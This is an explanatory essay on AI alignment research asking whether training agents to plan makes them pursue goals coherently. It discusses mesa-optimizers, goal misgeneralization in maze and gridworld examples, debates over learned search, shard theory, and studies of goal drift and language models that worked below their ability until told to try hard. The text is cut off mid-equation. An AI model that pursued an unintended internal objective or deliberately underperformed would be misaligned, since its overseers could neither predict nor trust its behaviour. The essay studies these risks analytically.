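# Does training agents to plan make them more coherently goal-directed?

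## What planning and coherent goal pursuit mean

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A policy with parameters $\theta$ gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. This definition does not specify how the network gets from $s$ to $a$. The network might react to features of the scene, or it might work out where several courses of action would lead, compare the results and act on the comparison. The latter is roughly what people mean by planning.

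Some AI safety researchers expect this difference to matter a great deal. They argue that a network that compares outcomes needs a standard to compare them by, and that it may keep applying that standard in situations its training never covered. If so, training an agent to plan tends to make it pursue a goal coherently. Sceptics reply that looking ahead is a skill tied to the domain in which the network learned it, and that a network can have this skill while its behaviour as a whole follows a loose collection of learned habits.

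### The red-door agent

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red, so a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have given the same results. The two rewards would differ in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, and the agent's success in training doesn't show which it would go to.

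That depends on what training left in the network. Suppose it left a bundle of heuristics, which are learned rules that map features of a situation to an action or a score without predicting consequences. Examples are turning towards a corridor with red in it, turning round at a dead end, and keeping the wall on the left when no red is in view. Rules like these might have found the door in every training maze. In the new maze, the agent still turns towards red and follows the wall when it sees none, so its final position depends on which rules fire and when. It may end up at a red object, go past a blue door, or go round in circles. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that the agent might fail to generalize.

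Suppose instead that the network predicts where each route leads and scores each route by whether it ends at a door. This planner finds a route to the blue door and walks it. A planner that scores routes by whether they end at something red does the same computation equally well but walks to a red object, even if it has to pass the blue door on the way. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended outcome in a new situation.

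One run through the maze may not distinguish the red-seeking planner from an agent that uses heuristics, since both can finish at a red object. A better test is to put a wall in front of the object, so that the only route to it first leads away. The planner takes the detour, while an agent that turns towards red gets stuck against the wall unless it also learned a rule for going around walls. An agent with enough rules is hard to tell apart from a planner on any finite set of mazes, which is one reason researchers study the inside of the network as well as its behaviour.

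The planner that seeks doors learned to recognise them from red examples. If its door detector relies on colour, its plans will also end at red objects that aren't doors, and there may be no fact about whether the error lies in its objective or its perception.

### Objectives inside and outside the network

The reward for reaching a door is the training objective: the reward or loss by which training selects the network. The standard by which a planner scores its own plans is its internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base objective and the mesa-objective, and they write the relation between them as

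$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

In the right-hand part, the planner chooses the policy that does best by its internal objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. This is an idealisation, since a real planner will fall short of the best policy. In the left-hand part, training chooses among planners. Training scores only the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$, not $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so it can select a planner with any internal objective that produces good behaviour on the training mazes. For example, "reach red" produces the same behaviour there as "reach a door".

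A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score high on an internal objective. The usual analogy is with evolution, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses to introduce the idea. Evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, yet humans act on objectives of their own. For example, a taste for sweet food once led people to scarce nutrition but now makes many of them overweight. Hubinger and colleagues also use the analogy, but only as an illustration, and warn that it would not hold up under close scrutiny.

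This definition concerns a system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search, although the person who designed it did. An observer can always find some objective that fits a system's behaviour, even if it is only the trivial one of doing whatever the system does. So the red-door agent's perfect record in training does not show that it has an internal objective.

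### When an agent counts as planning

A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent represents before taking them. Planning is choosing an action by forming plans and evaluating their predicted consequences at the time of decision. By this definition, an agent does not plan if it uses simulated experience only during training, to improve a policy that then reacts without looking ahead.

Older definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the environment. That would rule out the networks that matter most here, which have no such model but might still have learned to look ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped the requirement in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their test requires that the agent form plans, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. Whatever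 in the agent predicts how an action changes the situation counts as its transition model, even if nobody designed it as one.

Each part of planning requires a different kind of evidence. Bush and colleagues look for plans by training probes, which are small classifiers that read specific information from the network's activations, such as the direction in which the agent will later push a box. They look for evaluation by finding bad plans that the network drops or repairs before acting. They test for influence by editing the activations to encode a different plan and checking whether the agent then carries it out. This last test is needed because a probe might detect information that has no effect on what the agent does.

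Search is narrower than planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. An agent can plan without searching. For example, it might draft a single route, notice that it hits a wall and change the route to avoid it. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their own network, trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, does something similar. They found a plan that drives its moves but little sign of competing plans, though they have low confidence that competing plans are absent.

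A mesa-optimizer searches, and scores what it finds against an objective that it represents explicitly. The three-part test is less demanding, because a learned sense that a particular route is blocked or a particular push is a mistake could be enough to pass it, with no single objective behind these judgements. A network can therefore plan, on a reasonable reading of the word, without being the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

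### Three senses of coherence

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) divides agency into six abilities. He lists planning, consequentialism and coherence separately, so an agent may have more of one than another. Coherence covers at least three properties, and people often cite experiments that measure one as evidence for the others.

Choice consistency means that the agent's choices between outcomes fit one stable ranking. If it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. One measure is the chance that three randomly drawn options form a cycle, where the agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that this chance falls below 1% in the largest language models tested. Those models only stated their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on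 the one they had picked. Cycles again became rarer as the models became more capable.

Persistence means that the agent keeps pursuing the same outcome over time, despite obstacles and distractions. Consequential generalization means that the agent finds new ways to reach the same outcome in a new situation, as the red-seeking planner does when it takes the detour. An agent that only follows a rule of turning towards red has some persistence, since it turns back towards the object each time someone nudges it aside, but it can't get around the wall.

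Real agents show a similar gap between having consistent preferences and acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. None of the models reliably wrote better when the outcome was one it ranked highly. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over that done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance.

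Simply telling the models to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons, so they apparently weren't already doing their best. They may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, but promising money to a harmful cause did make their work worse. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because the models' training had probably targeted them. At a minimum, an agent that ranks outcomes consistently won't necessarily work towards the ones it ranks highest.

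*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes means-end behaviour from resistance to distraction in a gridworld experiment. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to walk to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The prompt had explained keys and doors, so this shows competent use of a means more than discovery of one. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The lapse was small, since the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs. But a learned habit of fetching keys would produce such detours, while a planner that scored routes only by how quickly they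 reached the goal would not make them.

Nor does knowing the goal guarantee keeping to it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told language models to run a fund for maximum profit while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. They measured drift at each step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

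where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that work against it. The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when none does. Over 30 steps every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed near 0. The picture changed when the newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already let drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered.

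### Four ways of training an agent to plan

"Training an agent to plan" can describe quite different procedures, which also differ in where the objective is represented. In built-in search, the designers write the search procedure and train only the components it uses. AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, works this way. Its Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations, and a trained network suggests moves and scores positions. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, while its successor MuZero learns a transition model. We know from the design of such systems that they search and where they compute the scores, but it is still an open question what the learned scores measure in positions unlike the training data.

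Designers can also leave out a search algorithm and reward the agent for succeeding at tasks that need foresight. Researchers often use Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because one careless push can make a level permanently unsolvable. Bush and colleagues study a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, with nothing built in to help it plan except the capacity to run several rounds of computation per move. It solves more levels when it gets "thinking steps", which are extra computation before it acts. If a network like this plans, it is a learned planner, and researchers have to look for both the plans and the standard used to score them.

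A third option is to train a network to imitate a search procedure's output. For example, one might run a shortest-path algorithm on thousands of mazes and train the network to reproduce the routes. The algorithm's target was the door, but the network is trained only to match the routes, by whatever method works. It could do this extremely well either by reconstructing something like the algorithm or by learning heuristics that approximate its answers.

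Developers train language models to write out their reasoning before they answer or act, reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Bush and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which gained its reasoning ability mainly through reinforcement learning and corrects its own mistakes as it reasons. People can read the plan if the text contains one, but finding out whether the text determines the action requires the third part of the planning test.

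### The assumption in the footnote

Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why varied environments might favour networks that search at run time, and then consider what such networks would search for. They connect these two steps with a premise stated in a footnote: "we assume that search provides sufficient structure to expect coherent objectives". They think this assumption is reasonable, but say that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives and that the question needs further work.

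There is already some evidence that planning may not be necessary for coherence. The language models in the preference studies rank outcomes very consistently, and those studies did not show that the models produce the rankings by searching over plans. But this evidence concerns only the consistency of choices, and Zhou and Ackerman's result gives reason not to infer much about goal pursuit from it.

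Whether planning is sufficient for coherent goal pursuit is the harder question, and the fear of goal-directed planners mostly rests on the assumption that it is. A red-door agent could search in every maze, laying out the possible routes, predicting where each one ends and taking the one it scores highest. But it could score the endpoints by colour in brightly lit mazes and by shape in dim ones, where colours are hard to make out. Each plan would be good by the standard used to choose it, yet no single outcome would explain where the agent goes, and turning down the lights halfway through a maze would send it somewhere else.

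## Why training might favour planning at run time

When an agent walks straight to the door of a maze, training may have ruled out the many worse routes in advance, by tuning the agent's heuristics until they steer it well. Alternatively, the trained agent may rule them out itself, by comparing routes once it is in the maze. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce an agent that searches instead of a network of well-tuned heuristics.

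Whether training favours planning at run time depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing by looking ahead in that game. Developers also tend to use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours heuristics. But chess has so many positions that most games soon reach a new one. Heuristics have to give good moves in all of them, while a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network without built-in search would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, at least with a realistic amount of computation.

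### Dividing the work between training and the agent

They back this up with a small model that measures the work in bits. One bit of optimization power cuts the set of remaining options in half, so singling out one route among 1,024 takes ten bits. Any given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits, and the model looks for the division of effort that supplies the most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \quad \text{subject to } P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

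- $N$ is the number of different instances in the environment, such as different mazes.
- $P$ is the total optimization power of training, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimization power that the trained agent applies in each instance at run time. An agent with $x = 0$ relies on heuristics alone.
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training must spend to produce an agent capable of $x$ bits of search.
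- $x^*$ is the value of $x$ that gives the most power per instance. The model assumes that training finds it.

Training uses the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits for heuristics and has to divide them among the $N$ instances. But the agent can apply all $x$ bits to whichever instance it is in, so only $P - f(x)$ is divided by $N$.

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. Suppose for illustration that $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that each further bit of search uses up more of $P$ than the last. The expression in brackets then has slope $1 - 2x/N$, which is zero at $x = N/2$.

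| Instances ($N$) | Best $x$ | Bits per instance from heuristics | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

With ten mazes, training can give each maze 100 bits of tuning, and the best searching agent improves on that by only 2.5 bits. With 60 mazes, each maze gets so little tuning that search almost doubles the total. Beyond about 63 mazes, the constraint takes effect. Training is then limited to 31.6 bits of search, since $31.6^2$ is about 1,000, and it puts no bits into heuristics.

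### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. In the model, nothing learned in one maze helps in the other 59, while a search procedure works in all of them. But real heuristics can work in many mazes, and turning round at a dead end helps in every one. If the 60 mazes fall into six families, and one set of heuristics works for a whole family, then $N$ is effectively 6, and the gain from search drops from 15 bits to 1.5.

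Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of their paper to a forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where one reader raised the same difficulty. The reader argued that pre-training a network on general data helps more as the number of later tasks grows, because the tasks share so much. The reader's example was GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. So a diverse environment may favour better general heuristics instead of search.

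A further assumption is that $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$, on the grounds that search is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. Another reader called this plainly false for practical optimizers, which rely on knowledge of their domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but very hard in general. If training has to build in such knowledge for each kind of instance, $f(x)$ rises with diversity too. A co-author of the paper agreed that $f(x)$ would vary, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need.

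The units are also rough. When a reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, the suggested answer was to take the share of all possible parameter settings that do at least as well as the trained network, and count the halvings, or bits, needed to reach that share. This is hard to make precise for continuous parameters. The model then adds these bits to the bits the agent supplies by choosing among actions, as if they were equivalent.

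Even where search would improve performance, training may fail to find it. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which should improve performance. Part of a search procedure may be no better than none, in which case no series of small improvements leads to the complete one. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. A smooth function like $x^2$ leaves the problem out, because the first bit of search requires almost nothing. Suppose instead that any search at all requires 500 bits, plus $x^2$. With ten mazes, the best searching agent now gets 52.5 bits per maze and heuristics get 100, so training should not favour search. With 60 mazes, search is still better, with 22.4 bits per maze against 16.7 for heuristics.

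### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on a diverse environment. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. For a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions, a list of the right turns takes up about 10,000 bits, while a standard program that finds a route through any maze fits in about ten lines of code. If training favours the shortest policy that works, training on a single maze might therefore produce an agent that can solve every maze.

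Compression requires structure to exploit. A classifier trained on random noise can do little but memorise. Chess and Go have enormous numbers of positions, but one strategy, searching with the help of heuristics, works in nearly all of them.

The maze example slightly overstates the case for search, though. An agent that keeps its left hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall. That rule is shorter than the route-finding program and involves no prediction or comparison. A preference for short policies favours general ones, but these include heuristics as well as search. Search has the advantage when simple rules do badly, for instance when the agent loses reward for every extra step and following the wall would take it round the whole maze.

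How strongly these pressures act depends on the network and the training method. Memory favours search because a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can store intermediate results and continue a computation that would not fit into a single pass. A bias towards simplicity also favours search, whether it comes from an explicit penalty on the weights, from the architecture or from the network's limited size. A penalty on computing time works against search because it favours working out answers in advance, during training. Hubinger and colleagues add that built-in search should reduce the pressure on a network to learn its own.

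### Search under a fixed computing budget

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that the compression argument wrongly treats "simple" as "short". The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It ignores how long the program takes to run. By this measure, one of the simplest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because they save programmers time, so explicit search with a simple objective looks natural to them.

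Gradient descent works under different constraints. The designers fix the size of the network, and with it the amount of computation per decision. Vendrov's example allows 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training then looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within those limits. Computation used to compare candidate plans is not available for better heuristics, and training gives little or no advantage to algorithms with shorter descriptions. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

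He makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as reinforcement learning in randomised mazes. Heuristics offer no shortcut there, so search has little disadvantage and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to favour it. He also accepts that evolution did select for short descriptions, since a genome has to specify a whole brain. Hubinger and colleagues make the same observation and agree that ordinary deep learning, which sets each weight directly, has no such bottleneck. This difference weakens the analogy between evolution and gradient descent as evidence that training will produce models that search.

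John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that Vendrov had an inefficient kind of search in mind. People planning a trip to the grocery store notice that time is the tightest constraint, find a gap in their calendar and then pick a shop near where they will be, rather than listing possible trips and scoring each one. Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" more broadly, to mean any process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan that achieves it.

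He gives two reasons why such a process could be efficient enough for training to favour it. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics, such as solving an easier version of the problem. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is a useful guide to which corridors to try first. A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm, explores paths in an order based partly on such estimates. Second, search is recursive. If a route from Los Angeles to Seattle goes through Sacramento, the procedure that finds the whole route can also find the leg to Sacramento. A network that reuses one procedure like this needs fewer parts.

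Vendrov replied that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He thought the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks, and he still rejected the compression argument. Wentworth had defended that argument on the grounds that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger part of the space that training explores. Vendrov answered that gradient descent, with the usual penalty on large weights, prefers networks with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. He argued that if most parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but his impression in 2022 was that performance fell sharply after a factor of about two.

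Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, found this unconvincing. He argued that it would already be a lot if half of all directions in parameter space were free, and that the free directions may not line up with individual parameters that one could delete. He also had preliminary mathematics suggesting that a preference for small weights might be nearly the same as a preference for short descriptions. Vendrov said that this would be a crux for him if it held up. The compression argument rests on an unsettled question about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours, and a preference for generality seems a safer basis for expecting search.

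In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis suggested a pressure towards planning that doesn't depend on simplicity. An agent that keeps meeting situations it has never seen can't have memorised the answers, so it has to work some of them out at run time. This is close to the original argument from diversity and has the same weakness, since good general heuristics can also handle some new situations.

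### Whether heuristics could be enough

A critic in the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* went further than Vendrov and claimed that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance on realistic tasks. The critic's main example was AlphaZero, which would still play very well without its tree search and would probably improve with a larger network and more training. A network of unlimited size could store the best move for every chess position. The critic still expected the best agent at any given level of computation to combine a learned network with a small built-in search.

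However, strong play without built-in search doesn't show that a network isn't planning. One of the paper's authors replied that AlphaZero's network alone plays at about the level of an International Master, a strong human title below grandmaster, and that nobody knew how much searching went on inside it. If the network has learned to look ahead, its strength is evidence for learned planning rather than against it. The critic's position does lead to the testable prediction that if a network has learned something like a tree search, a larger network trained in the same way should not use one.

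The critic also doubted that learned search would generalize well. A search is only as good as the agent's knowledge of its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. AlphaZero is given the rules of chess. In the video games Dota and StarCraft, the agent has to learn how the world responds, and the leading systems for those games used trained policies without a built-in tree search. Not knowing the rules is a serious practical obstacle, though MuZero shows that a built-in search doesn't always need them in advance.

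Another participant offered a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to the end of a string, and a hash function scrambles the result after each turn. The first player wins if the string, written in binary, begins with a 1 after ten turns. The output of a good hash function looks random, so a player can't tell which letter is better from any visible feature of the string. But there are only 1,024 possible sequences of moves, and a player who works through them can choose well. The critic replied that the claim was about realistic tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic".

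The example at least refutes the claim that heuristics can always replace search within reasonable limits on memory and computation. It also shows that search is necessary when small changes in the agent's actions have large effects on the outcome and the agent can only tell which changes are good by working out their consequences. Sokoban is partly like this, because two pushes that look alike can differ in whether they leave the level solvable, but it also has patterns that a network can learn to recognise, such as a box stuck in a corner.

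### A continuum between heuristics and search

Several of these disagreements are partly about words. A reader asked Vendrov why a network had to contain either pure search or none, and expected training to produce a large stock of heuristics together with a much more efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, ranging from programs that list possible actions and evaluate the consequences of each to programs that go straight from input to action. He expected gradient descent to produce something closer to the second kind, where he placed the thermostat. In the same discussion, another reader was certain that AlphaZero's network performs search, while Vendrov expected it not to. They concluded that they were probably using different definitions.

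People move along this continuum as they learn. Someone new to a puzzle game tries out moves and takes them back. With practice, they recognise the solutions to easy levels at a glance, but return to trial and error on harder ones. A trained agent might likewise look ahead only where its heuristics fail. Some agents learn when to plan as well as how.

Vendrov's argument therefore weakens the case for planning less than its title suggests. His objection concerns the comparison of many candidate plans, and he says gradient descent might still select for internal representations of outcomes. Most of the objection doesn't apply to a network that only drafts and repairs one plan, since this takes far less computation than generating and ranking a hundred.

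Both sides roughly agree that learned planning is most likely when the environment has many new instances and few shortcuts, and the network has enough memory and computing steps to work out a plan before it acts. A recurrent network that plays Sokoban comes close to meeting these conditions. Finding planning in such a network would show that gradient descent can produce it, but would be weak evidence about networks whose tasks reward broad, reusable heuristics.

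If the pressures towards planning win, we can conclude only that the agent plans. The model of Hubinger and colleagues doesn't represent the standard by which the agent compares its options, so the door-seeking and red-seeking planners could apply the same $x$ bits of search. The general-purpose search that Wentworth describes takes its goal as an input, so an agent could use the same procedure to pursue different goals in different mazes.

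## Whether a planning procedure brings one stable objective with it

A navigation app plans by comparing routes, predicting how long each will take and recommending the fastest. But it has no destination of its own, and it directs one driver to a hospital and the next to a casino. If a learned planner works like this, we could find it inside a network and still know little about what the agent will try to achieve.

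The expectation that planners pursue goals coherently depends on a chain of steps:

1. A planner has to score its plans.
2. The agent represents the criterion by which it scores them.
3. The same criterion applies in every situation.
4. The criterion stays the same over time.
5. In a new situation, the agent therefore steers towards the same outcomes as before.

Hubinger and colleagues come close to this chain in discussing agents after training, when their actions no longer depend on the training objective. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its internal objective, so the researchers expect it to keep optimizing for that objective when its surroundings change. Its behaviour may then look like coherent attempts to move the world in one direction. This assumes that the agent has one such objective and keeps it.

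### What a planner has to score

Planning by definition involves evaluating plans, but the evaluation can be minimal. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut described deliberation as proposing an option and then either promoting it or not. His example was someone who has to fit a line to data, remembers a standard formula, thinks it will work and applies it. The evaluation made a difference, because the person would have looked for another method if the data had had too many dimensions for the formula to be practical. But they considered only one option and never ranked outcomes.

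To pursue a goal coherently, a planner also has to judge plans by where they lead. An agent that scores routes through a maze by how many left turns they contain can search as thoroughly as any other planner and never change its criterion, but it does not try to reach any particular place in the maze.

Whether the agent represents its criterion is partly a matter of definition, since Hubinger and colleagues only call a system an optimizer if it represents an objective explicitly. In a trained network, the objective could be a destination in memory or a value function that assigns a score to every situation. But one value function can contain several standards. The agent that scores endpoints by colour in bright mazes and by shape in dim ones mathematically has a single function whose inputs include the lighting. To establish that an objective is stable, researchers therefore have to check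 whether an outcome's score stays the same when irrelevant features of the situation change.

### Search takes its goal as an input

The general-purpose search that Wentworth has in mind accepts any of a wide range of goals. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested calling this "general-purpose planning", because "search" makes people think of algorithms that list options and discard the bad ones. Under either name, an agent that relies on such a process acts roughly like this:

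$$\pi(s) = \text{first action of } \mathrm{Search}(g, s), \qquad g = G(s, m).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $m$ is the agent's memory, $g$ is the goal, and $G$ is whatever in the agent supplies the goal. The search procedure does not guarantee that the same criterion applies in every situation or that it stays the same over time. The first requires $G$ to return the same goal for every $s$, and the second requires that changes in $m$ do not affect $G$.

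Wentworth expects training to favour search that is "retargetable" in this way, because even an agent with one final destination must plan routes to places along the way. He adds that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal, because most plans in the same environment run into the same few constraints. For example, straight-line distance helps with road trips to almost anywhere, and someone with a full calendar does well to pick a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Training could therefore produce a transition model, a stock of heuristics and a search procedure that are all more or less neutral between goals.

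Wentworth's example of a general problem-solver is Benito, who works on the forum where Wentworth posts. In a couple of years, Benito built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and set moderation policies. This breadth is good evidence that Benito can plan, but not that he has one overriding objective, since he may have taken on new objectives as his job required them.

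Wentworth expects a relatively high chance that trained systems will contain a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective. Engineers might then make a system safe by finding and replacing that objective. But another part of the agent formulates the problems that the module solves. If engineers replace the objective once, that part may supply a new one at the next step.

But an agent can be coherent even if the input to its planning procedure changes. The goals that $G$ supplies form a coherent whole if one of them explains the rest. For example, a driver who heads for Sacramento because it is on the way to Seattle has one goal throughout, and will drop Sacramento if the road from there to Seattle closes. A driver following a rule such as "when near Sacramento, go there" would still go to Sacramento after that road closed.

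Some planners are also tied more closely to one objective than Wentworth's. A chess engine such as Stockfish relies on judgements about which positions are likely to win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could reuse the search, but would have to replace most of those judgements and all the tables of solved endgames. A network that learned chess might therefore have a very stable objective, because everything it learned about evaluating positions depends on that objective. But this stability would give little reason to expect the network to pursue anything outside chess.

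Whether a goal stays stable depends on where it is stored. An agent cannot lose a goal stored in its weights unless training resumes, but a goal in its memory or in the text it reads can change with each observation. In the experiment by Menon and colleagues, some of the language models that took over a drifting portfolio failed to return to the assigned goal, even though their weights were fixed.

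### Three agents with a key, a door and a coin

A small gridworld shows how much the source of the goal matters. It is nine squares wide and five high. A wall fills the middle column, except for a locked door in the middle row. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row. There is a key in the top left corner and a coin at the right end of the middle row. The agent moves one square at a time, picks up the key by stepping on it, and opens the door by stepping on it with the key. Touching a coin ends the episode and earns the reward. The shortest solution takes 12 steps: two to the key, six to the door and four to the coin. Suppose training produces three different agents that all solve the level in 12 steps.

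- The **coin planner** searches over complete routes. It scores each by whether it ends at a coin and prefers shorter ones.
- The **goal-switching agent** has an equally good search procedure, but learned rules supply the goal. If it sees a key and has none, the goal is the key. If it has a key and sees a locked door, the goal is the door. Otherwise, the goal is the nearest coin.
- The **door planner** can represent only one kind of subgoal, an open door. It plans the route to the key and on to the door. Once the door opens, a habit takes over and the agent keeps walking in the same direction.

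If the door is gone but the gap and the key remain, the coin planner walks through the gap and reaches the coin in 8 steps. The goal-switching agent still fetches the key because it sees one, and takes 12 steps. The door planner has nothing to plan for, and its walking habit starts only when a door opens, so it wanders about the left-hand room.

The next test restores the door and adds a second coin in the bottom right corner of the left-hand room. The coin planner takes the new coin in 5 steps and never touches the key. The goal-switching agent fetches the key and opens the door, which takes 8 steps. The nearest coin is then 3 steps behind it, so it turns back. The door planner opens the door and walks on to the original coin.

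| Agent | Training level | Door removed | Second coin added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin planner | 12 steps | 8 steps, ignores the key | 5 steps, takes the new coin |
| Goal-switching agent | 12 steps | 12 steps, fetches a useless key | 11 steps, opens the door and turns back |
| Door planner | 12 steps | Wanders | 12 steps, takes the original coin |

The coin planner is the only one of the three with a fixed objective about coins, but when the second coin is present, it appears to have given up its target. The door planner has no plans about coins, yet it appears the most persistent because it ignores the nearby coin and keeps to the old target.

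Even if a planner has a fixed objective, that does not fully settle how it will behave. The training levels never had more than one coin, so training could equally have produced a planner that tries to reach the right-hand end of the grid, or one that tries to collect every coin. The first planner would ignore the new coin. If the episode continued after one coin was collected, the second planner would fetch the key, then the new coin, then go through the door to the old one, which takes 16 steps. All of these agents plan competently for one objective, but at most one has the objective the designers intended.

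The goal-switching agent is also competent on each leg. If a new wall blocks its path to the key, it finds another way. An experimenter who tested only that leg would see consequential generalization and might conclude that the agent pursues a stable goal.

Someone could also argue that this agent has a single objective that values both keys and coins. An experiment could distinguish such a complicated objective from a set of rules by removing the door and moving the key further and further away. An agent that weighs keys against steps should stop fetching the key at some distance, while one following a rule to fetch any key in view would fetch it at any distance as long as it could see it. Researchers have since found goals that depend on context in a network trained on mazes.

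### Motivations that depend on context

Turner, Quintin Pope and others have developed shard theory, according to which reinforcement learning normally produces something like the goal-switching agent. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving the gripper towards it. Other rewards might create a second shard that steers the robot back to its charger. The robot may use the same planning ability for both tasks, and its surroundings affect which shard is stronger.

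This account draws on Turner's view that trained agents do not, in general, optimize reward. Reward changes the network without requiring it to represent or value reward. Turner argues that training selects agents for getting high reward, but selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. In the gridworld, that includes reaching the coin, being in the right-hand room and having opened a door. A single training objective can therefore leave an agent with several motivations.

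A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, set out the main dispute over this view. Turner holds that the proofs that agents end up maximizing reward rely on assumptions too narrow to apply to future systems. For example, some require the agent to try every action in every situation, which no real agent could survive. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

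The disagreement is partly about which algorithms are in question. Turner was writing about methods that adjust a policy directly. If designers instead build a search that scores plans by predicted reward, the system optimizes predicted reward. Turner also now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about getting it. However, he does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

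A more general objection is that shards can't stay separate if they share a planner. The planner has to choose one plan, so it has to compare a plan that ends at the charger with one that ends at the bin. One simple way to write the comparison is

$$\text{score}(\text{plan} \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, u_i(\text{plan}),$$

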